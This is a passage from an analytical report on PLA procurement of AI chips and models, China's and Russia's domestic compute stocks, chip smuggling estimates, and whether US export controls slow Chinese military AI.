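Nearly all the chips CSET identified in the 2020 contracts were American designs, but the PLA now asks for Chinese hardware as well. Many of the tenders in McFaul and Bresnick's collection require domestic technology. In an October 2025 story carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters also reported that tenders and patents showed demand for Huawei's chips among PLA affiliates.

Servers bought under a requirement for domestic equipment may still contain American chips. According to WireScreen, military units often tried to put Nvidia chips into servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur so that the purchases would look domestic. An analyst who counts only brands would therefore underestimate the PLA's use of American chips, and a search for "Nvidia" would miss the Huawei orders.

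Chinese chips are good enough for some of this work. The Chinese company DataExa sells a military language model called Tianji, for tasks such as planning missions and compiling intelligence. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, says the largest version has more than 130 billion parameters and seems to need six Huawei Ascend 910 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible, since 130 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up 260 gigabytes and the six chips have 384 gigabytes in total.

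Chinese military units still ask for Nvidia chips, probably because the chips are faster and most AI software was written for them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail the best from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

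### What the purchases could train

Most of the known requests are far too small for pretraining. Beihang University, another defence-focused institution, bought only four A800s in April 2026.

In the largest contract in WireScreen's collection, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology awarded 396 million yuan (about $55 million) to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 servers, or 835,000 yuan per server. Chinese institutions paid 81,000 to 86,000 yuan for an A100 in 2026, so this budget could cover eight A100s per server, with money left for the rest of the machine. The cluster would then have about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s. This figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because the servers may contain fewer AI chips or none.

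One Chinese supplier charged 10 yuan for an hour on an H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. At that price, Paratera's 20 million yuan contract would buy 2 million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running for a year. The table compares these purchases, using the same 40 per cent utilisation as before.

| Purchase | H100-equivalents | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | Pretraining a model like DeepSeek V3 |
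|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory's request | 16 | 18 hours | 16 years |
| Logistics force's rented time | about 230 for a year | 75 minutes | 14 months |
| Defence university's cluster | up to about 1,200 | 15 minutes | 80 days |

The defence university could own a machine capable of pretraining a model that was good by 2024 standards. Even this machine would need 66 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the hardware in these records isn't enough for the PLA to compete with the leading companies. The university also builds supercomputers for scientific simulation, and the contract's size and price don't indicate that it wanted this one for language models. The logistics force's rented time would run out two months before a V3-sized run finished, and the force probably divides that time among many users with small jobs.

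The rest of the evidence is also consistent with the military adapting models that others have pretrained. The PLA laboratory named two finished models in its request for H100s, and Northwestern Polytechnical's rental contracts specify fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which start from a pretrained model.

### Which models the PLA asks for

DeepSeek is the name that appears most often in the purchasing records. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of PLA purchasing documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen such tenders and could not verify all of the ones Jamestown found.

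PLA units have sought DeepSeek for uses well beyond office work. In August 2025 one unit wanted a system with DeepSeek to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units, according to McFaul and Bresnick, wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

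The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China added more cases in a joint report on 20 November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from an Indian news agency, describes several of them:

- In October 2024 a military buyer wanted the GLM models of Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, on an office network where it could adapt them.
- In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
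- In May it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, all on an internal network with no internet access.
- A notice of 2 July specified DeepSeek or Qwen for drafting medical records and helping with clinical decisions.

The committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek. The notice contains the same phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui notice and may be for a later stage of the same project, so the two shouldn't count as independent cases without further checking.

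Because the models in the May project are open-weight, a unit can choose among several companies' models and replace one when a better one comes out. It can also use DeepSeek's models without buying anything from DeepSeek. Many tenders require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it could not have met that requirement in 2024 or 2025, but another company can install its models.

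A tender for one of these models is also better evidence of eventual use than a tender for H100s, because export controls can stop a chip from arriving, but anyone can download DeepSeek. The tenders alone support the claim that many units have tried to install the models. McFaul and Bresnick make the stronger claim that the PLA is deploying them. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

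The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Some defence researchers want a more specialised model. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, found a patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources. The application describes a method, so the institute may never have built the model. If it did, it would have had the same reason as the Pentagon to train it on a secure site.

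### Deliveries, secrecy and scale

WireScreen's announcement says the PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia's best chips, but The Wire China, a news magazine that examined the same data, notes that the records don't show whether the restricted chips ever reached the military. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. An award notice doesn't prove delivery, but it is stronger evidence than a request because Chinese law requires purchasing agencies to check that a supplier can deliver before they announce the winner.

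In 2022 the company Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract worth 780,000 yuan to supply accelerator chips to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong province. The records don't show whether it delivered the chips, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. American officials therefore seem to have had evidence about the company beyond this tender.

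Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. A few dozen is hard to reconcile with the over 540 records that name chip models, unless most of the requests failed, because a single record can cover sixteen chips or more. But the total number of chips can't be calculated from these records, because some are for a single workstation and the same purchase can appear as a plan, a tender and an award. Even several thousand chips would be a small part of the roughly 140,000 that one Washington research centre estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024.

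None of these collections includes classified purchases or computers that the PLA uses without buying them, for example through an arrangement with a national supercomputing centre. The absence of a frontier-sized training cluster from these records is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't have one. Outsiders also find it hard to check the individual cases. The tenders in CSET's February study are no longer online, and the study omits references to them because they are sensitive.

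CSET has announced two further studies, one on the PLA's purchases of language models and one on its requests for compute. Neither was on CSET's list of reports in early October 2026. The compute study should show more clearly how many chips PLA units have publicly requested, but it will also have trouble accounting for secret purchases and chips that never arrived.

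## How much computing power can a state under chip controls assemble at home?

At the end of 2025, China had AI chips on its territory equal to roughly 2 million H100s, and it probably has about 3 million now. The PLA's known purchases are a tiny part of that. Companies own most of the rest, and the PLA can rent from them, as its logistics force did from Paratera.

The table shows where the 2025 total comes from. Most of the figures are from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counted chips by origin. The smuggling figure is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on more cases. Both sources convert chips to H100-equivalents using each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers.

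| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| **Total in China** | **about 2 million** | **about 1.5 to 3 million** |
| Rented abroad (not in China) | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The range for the total assumes that the errors in the first three rows are independent.

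Two cross-checks give similar results, but neither is strong. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance cameras and training runs need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total with rented chips included. But the total would be 5.6 million if 10 per cent were working, and 1.9 million if 30 per cent were.

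The other check is an official figure from a speech on a Chinese government website, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what an H100 does on 16-bit numbers. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

### Legal imports

H20s make up nearly half of the legal total. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, but each has only 0.15 of an H100's computing power, so together they equal 224,000 H100s. The 116,000 H800s are more useful for training because they calculate as fast as H100s. The rest are A100s from before the controls, A800s and a few chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

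H200 exports could have changed these proportions in 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China that year, which would have more than doubled the stock. Actual sales were far smaller. AsiaOne reports that in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and has since stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

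Beijing has let only some H200s into the mainland. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending import approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that companies must keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

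The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the same assumed price, that many chips would cost $15 billion to $18 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters, other sellers supplied them, or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, Beijing could add 600,000 H100-equivalents to the mainland's stock by approving the imports, even though Nvidia has stopped shipping.

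Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips that comply with the controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to the same Reuters report. A compliant card has a TPP below 4,800, or at most 0.3 of an H100, so the order could provide up to 900,000 H100-equivalents. Graphics cards usually have slower memory and slower links to each other than AI chips, so they suit inference better than large training runs. The totals in this section exclude these cards because they may not all be delivered.

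### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made stock. The table compares recent Ascends with Nvidia's chips. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits inference more than calculating speed does.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 |
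| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

Both versions of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, calculate more slowly than the 910C, its main chip for 2025, probably because Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls.

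SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so it prints such circuits in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

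SMIC also has a lower yield, which is the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, any defect ruins a die and the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres and the 950 has two of about 400. If D were 0.3, an illustrative figure, 14 per cent of the larger dies would work and 30 per cent of the smaller ones. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore give more than twice as much working silicon, which is probably why Huawei accepted a slower chip.

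Even so, SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that all of it could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Ascend gets only part of that capacity, because Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips need the same production lines.

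The scarcer part is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it this year. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to get;
- 430,000 of the 910C, with foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers;
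- 320,000 of the 950DT, of which 240,000 have Chinese HBM and the rest smuggled HBM.

Together they provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Nvidia will make. Without foreign or slower memory, Huawei could make only the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, which provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects that figure to reach about a million a year by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then.

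Estimates of Huawei's output have risen a lot. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire used 400,000 as his main assumption and 800,000 as a deliberately high one. Epoch AI now thinks 800,000 is about right, so the official estimate was probably much too low. The comparison with Nvidia changes less, because even McGuire's high assumption put Huawei's output at only 5 per cent of Nvidia's for 2025 and 4 per cent for 2026.

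*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it couldn't meet demand. A better chip design won't help much if Huawei can't get enough memory for it.

Other Chinese designers add less. Cambricon, one of the larger ones, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. Its chips so far have averaged about a quarter of an H100's computing power, so meeting the target would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

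Ascends also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. On paper, the 910C should perform 77 per cent as well as an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 per cent as well. Part of the problem is that CANN, the software used to run models on Ascends, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

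Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks and is worth about 295 H100s on paper, while a single Nvidia rack of 72 B200s is worth 180. A system of 8,192 Ascend 950s is due at the end of 2026, but data will take longer to travel between distant chips in it, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows training.

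### Smuggled chips

Smugglers can get chips into China through front companies that buy servers in a third country and send them on, cloud companies that import more chips than they install, and small dealers who bring in a few at a time. Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled through 2025 using evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and of chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI added up cases of alleged chip diversion from indictments and press investigations and got a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

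Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. In Megaspeed's case, it allowed for the possibility that none did. It then raised the total to include undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators have found between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

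For the second, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by what each one sells. Wall Street Journal and New York Times reporters had each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

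Epoch AI drew many random values from both distributions and averaged them, with more weight on the first, to get its median of 660,000. The two methods aren't fully independent, because several cases are in both lists and some of the servers reporters saw for sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 is equally fragile, since news of the Supermicro case alone raised Zakaria's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

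C4ADS (2026) adds evidence about routes rather than volume. Its September report traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The 56 chips it found in university contracts cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the shipments would have contained around 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that documents name explicitly. It also found possible ties to China in Megaspeed's ownership, which make the suspicion about the missing chips more plausible but don't show where the chips went.

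Prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones in large clusters, because Nvidia won't repair them.

### Capacity rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. This is the least certain number in the account, because cloud companies don't publish how much of their compute Chinese customers use. Zakaria added up known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for unreported ones.

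He doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside one data centre, so the developer can be far away. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. A stronger objection is that a military renting this capacity would depend on a foreign supplier, so rented capacity doesn't belong in the domestic total. The November rule on remote access may also reduce rented capacity.

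### The gap with the United States

Adding Huawei's 2026 output, Cambricon's target and about 90,000 H200s to the 2 million from 2025 gives 3.1 million H100-equivalents in China. This total leaves out chips smuggled in 2026, for which there is no good estimate yet, and does not subtract chips that have failed. Some of the 2026 output is also still on its way to customers. A reasonable range is 2 to 5 million.

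The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. It cites only forthcoming work and shows no calculation, but other figures imply a similar ratio. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents when ChinaTalk made its count, so these companies had about 14 million, seven times what was in China. If they also get 70 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, they will have about 30 million, ten times as much as China. The ratio falls to about seven if the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted as China's.

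The gap in production is wider, at 50 to 100 times by IFP's estimate. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia gives about 25 times for 2026, or nearly 200 times if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM. IFP attributes the difference between production and access to licensed sales, smuggling, cloud services, and foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese companies that order through intermediaries.

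American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese companies, but IFP puts their lead at only about eight months. It cites an industry estimate that the lead would be about seven months longer if Chinese companies couldn't train on the outputs of American models. The gap may have narrowed since August. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models. The real gap could be longer when the companies' unreleased models are counted.

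### Russia

Russia has much less to work with than China. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, uses a process of around 90 nanometres, which was advanced in the early 2000s, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia therefore has to get nearly all its AI chips from abroad despite sanctions, whereas China could keep adding to its stock even if every import stopped. In 2021 the internet company Yandex built what was then Russia's fastest supercomputer with 1,592 Nvidia A100s, equal to about 500 H100s. A training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents would need twenty such machines.

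### How much of China's stock a training run would occupy

A state can't freely use the whole national stock of chips for a training run, because the chips are spread among many owners and most are already in use. Large runs also need thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, and many of China's chips, such as the H20 and the 950PR, are better suited to inference.

None of this matters much for a run on 100 H100-equivalents. One of the internet companies could do a run on about 10,000 with the H200s it received this year. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents built from the 950DT would need 200,000 chips, more than 60 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output of that model, so it would be much harder to assemble than its share of the stock suggests. The table uses the low, central and high figures for the current stock and assumes 40 per cent utilisation, as before.

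| H100-equivalents in the run | Training compute in 90 days | Share of 2 million | Share of 3 million | Share of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.005% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5% | 3.3% | 2% |

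## Do chip controls slow military AI?

A chip shortage doesn't affect everyone in a country equally, because the government can give its armed forces first claim on whatever chips there are. The shortage "binds" a military, meaning that the military gets less compute than it would otherwise use, only when:

**military need > national compute × the share the government will reserve for the military**

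Below that threshold, civilian users bear the shortage. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes what that can look like. In November 2026, Chinese users who don't pay for DeepSeek reported that it was cutting off long conversations, capping daily use and limiting the length of inputs. These free users lost service long before anyone with a stronger claim to the compute did, although DeepSeek was saving compute for its own reasons and nobody has suggested that the PLA took its chips.

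Controls can also affect a military indirectly by slowing the civilian companies whose models it uses. That effect doesn't depend on the threshold and is harder to measure.

### Three sizes of training run

Beijing has not published the share it would reserve, so the 1 to 5 per cent used here is illustrative. That would be 30,000 to 150,000 of the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in China. The table compares three training runs with the national stock and, as a check, with China's official defence budget of about 1.8 trillion yuan in 2025. The costs are based on the 437,350 yuan that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid per H200 in October.

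| Run | H100-equivalents | Share of stock | Cost of chips | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 16 for 18 hours | 0.0005% | 7 million yuan | 0.0004% |
| Medium: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Llama 3.1 | 10,000 for 90 days | 0.3% | 4.4 billion yuan | 0.2% |
| Frontier: 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the largest runs of mid-2026 | 640,000 for 90 days | 21% | 280 billion yuan | 16% |

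The small run needs almost two thousand times less compute than the lowest threshold, so it would stay below that threshold under any plausible error in the estimates of China's chip stock. The medium run takes a third of the compute available at 1 per cent. The military could train this model if a company gave up 10,000 good chips for three months.

The frontier run needs more than four times the highest threshold. Spreading it over a year would reduce this to about 160,000 chips, but the model would be a year older when it was finished. The 21 per cent figure understates the difficulty, because many Chinese chips are poor at training. If the government took a fifth of the country's compute, it would also leave less for the laboratories that make the PLA's models.

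The largest training runs are also growing faster than China's chip stock, which grew by only about half in 2026. If these runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, those of mid-2027 will use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 2.9 million H100s for 90 days. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for one laboratory to keep up. He thought China could match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps runs several times larger. He expected that it would no longer be able to keep up by 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

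It isn't clear that Beijing wants such a run for military purposes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence. The PLA's known requests are consistent with this.

### Denying chips to military buyers

Controls can delay a particular PLA unit's project even when the PLA as a whole could easily get sixteen chips. The threshold is based on the assumption that the government can move compute to whoever needs it in the armed forces, but a unit in the provinces has its own small budget and can't order Alibaba to hand over a server. It publishes a tender and hopes a dealer can deliver, and some of these tenders fail.

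The best argument for denial as a goal in itself is that a unit that fails to get H100s has to wait, pay more, or use Chinese chips with less mature software. Bresnick has found no indication that American companies supply the PLA, and thinks its chips probably come from third-party distributors. Better enforcement could put some of these distributors out of business.

Enforcement would have to be extremely good to keep the PLA from getting small clusters. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. If enforcement had stopped 99 per cent of that, 6,600 would still have arrived, enough for about 400 clusters of sixteen. Enforcement that strict would badly hurt a Chinese company that wanted 100,000 chips, but a determined military buyer could still get sixteen.

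The purchasing records don't settle whether denying the PLA advanced chips works. Many American policymakers see the PLA's requests for Nvidia chips as proof that the controls should be tighter. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) disputes that interpretation. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. The records show that military buyers want the chips, so denying them would have some value if it succeeded. They also show that buyers were still trying years after the controls began, presumably because some of them get the chips.

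US policy has also been inconsistent. In a brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, points out that the Commerce Department authorised exports of the same chip model that parts of China's defence industry had requested (FDD, 2026).

### Slowing the civilian laboratories

McFaul and Bresnick make the most important argument that controls matter even for small military users. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA adopts those models, many of which were trained on American-designed chips. Slowing the laboratories should therefore slow the PLA, even if every PLA unit can easily get its own chips.

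There is good evidence that scarce compute limits Chinese AI laboratories. David Feith, who testified to Congress in June 2026, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the new rule on remote access could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from working groups at the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that H200 chip exports would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

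McFaul and Bresnick don't estimate how much the PLA loses, and say that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about its use of AI. The lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough limit on that loss. If Chinese laboratories would have matched American ones had they been able to buy any chip, the controls account for the whole lag, currently estimated at three to eight months. If the laboratories would have trailed anyway, for lack of money or experience, the controls account for less. They could account for more only if China would otherwise have been ahead.

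### How far behind open-weight models are

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's benchmark score and finding when the best closed model first reached it. Raschka's figure of about three months, from the previous section, is for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June, The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, put the lag at three to six months and mentioned that Epoch AI's estimate was closer to seven. The Institute for Progress's August figure of eight months compares the two countries' companies. These estimates use different tests and dates, so they don't prove that the gap has shrunk from eight months to three.

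All of them leave out models that companies keep private, in both China and the United States. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent may have models that outsiders have never tested.

Distillation shortens the lag caused by China's limited access to chips. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a Chinese laboratory can copy an American model's capabilities in months, using far less compute than it took to develop them, and chip controls do little to stop it. But a laboratory that learns mainly from other companies' models will usually stay behind them. Chip controls would matter more if American companies could prevent distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google formed a coalition for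 this purpose in 2026.

Open weights also weaken the controls because users don't have to pretrain a model themselves. *Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) argues that China's open models let its companies innovate close to the frontier despite having much less compute. Because the companies share methods, a technique that saves compute at one soon reaches the others. Luong adds that open models reduce the compute needed to put AI to work in factories and robots, which then produce data for further improvement. Controls on training chips don't restrict that process. Her examples are industrial, but a military that collects data from drones or exercises could benefit in the same way.

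Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. This would probably matter little to the PLA, which could buy a closed model from a Chinese company or rely on the government to obtain one. It would matter much more to Russia, which has few chips and no AI laboratory as good as China's.

### Whether a few months matter to a military

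Armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage, so The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months in AI "effectively meaningless" in military terms. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever has better operational data, connects the models to command systems and deploys them faster.

That argument works only if adoption is the bottleneck. A military that has to wait three months for a model before it can start building a planning system around it will finish three months late, even if building the system takes two years. But if the military is still struggling to install last year's model, a delay to this year's model doesn't slow it down.

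Many of the PLA's tenders set deadlines of three to six months and allow more than one model, so a unit with a working system could probably install a newer one soon after its release. But Bresnick describes a force whose officers lack experience and whose own strategists distrust its chain of command. Better models won't fix these problems quickly, although the PLA hopes that AI can compensate for them.

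The US military faces the same problem, because it benefits from a three-month lead only if it uses the newest models. Until the Pentagon meets its target of fielding them within 30 days of release, its own delays reduce that lead.

A lag of a few months might matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes this as the main point of dispute over US policy. One side, including Anthropic, argues that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. If AI systems could build their own successors without human help, the leader might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The other side, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, treats self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. If that side is right, a three-month lag gives China's rivals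 a modest advantage that they have to keep renewing.

### Wide deployment and simulation

A military that has a good model may want to run many copies of it. Bresnick thinks a lack of advanced hardware may limit the PLA's ambition to deploy AI across all its missions. This is the most plausible way for a chip shortage to constrain the PLA directly, and rough arithmetic shows where the constraint would begin.

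DeepSeek V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. Providing each of the PLA's roughly 2 million troops with a million tokens a day would take about 17,000 H100s, or 0.6 per cent of China's stock. This assumes that the chips run at 10 per cent of their maximum speed, since inference often has to wait for memory. If units kept their own servers on closed networks and used them only a fifth of the time, they would need five times as many chips, or about 86,000, which is close to 3 per cent of the stock.

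AI agents could use more compute. A million agents that each read and write an average of 200 tokens a second, day and night, would need about 150,000 H100s. That is the full 5 per cent in the illustration, which would leave nothing for the PLA's other uses. Larger models would raise these figures and more efficient ones would lower them. In a war, the PLA would want more compute, but Beijing would also be willing to reserve a much larger share.

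The case that chip controls slow military work is weaker for simulation, because China has had longer to find substitutes. In 2015 the United States blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centres, which kept Intel from supplying new processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The upgrade arrived at least two years late, with Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's. But another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest in 2016 using only domestic processors.

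### Weapons that don't need the chips

Most of the PLA's current weapons contain much simpler chips than those under export controls. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, said in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* (October 2023) that active weapons mostly used ordinary 45- and 28-nanometre chips. These are generations older than an H100, and China can make them itself. Zhou accepted that the PLA also wanted supercomputers and large language models, but said China had developed its own chips for those.

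He was right about the weapons. His claim about language models looks weaker three years later, because DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips and PLA units have kept asking for Nvidia's. But Zhipu has since released a model it trained on Chinese chips, so the claim is becoming more accurate.

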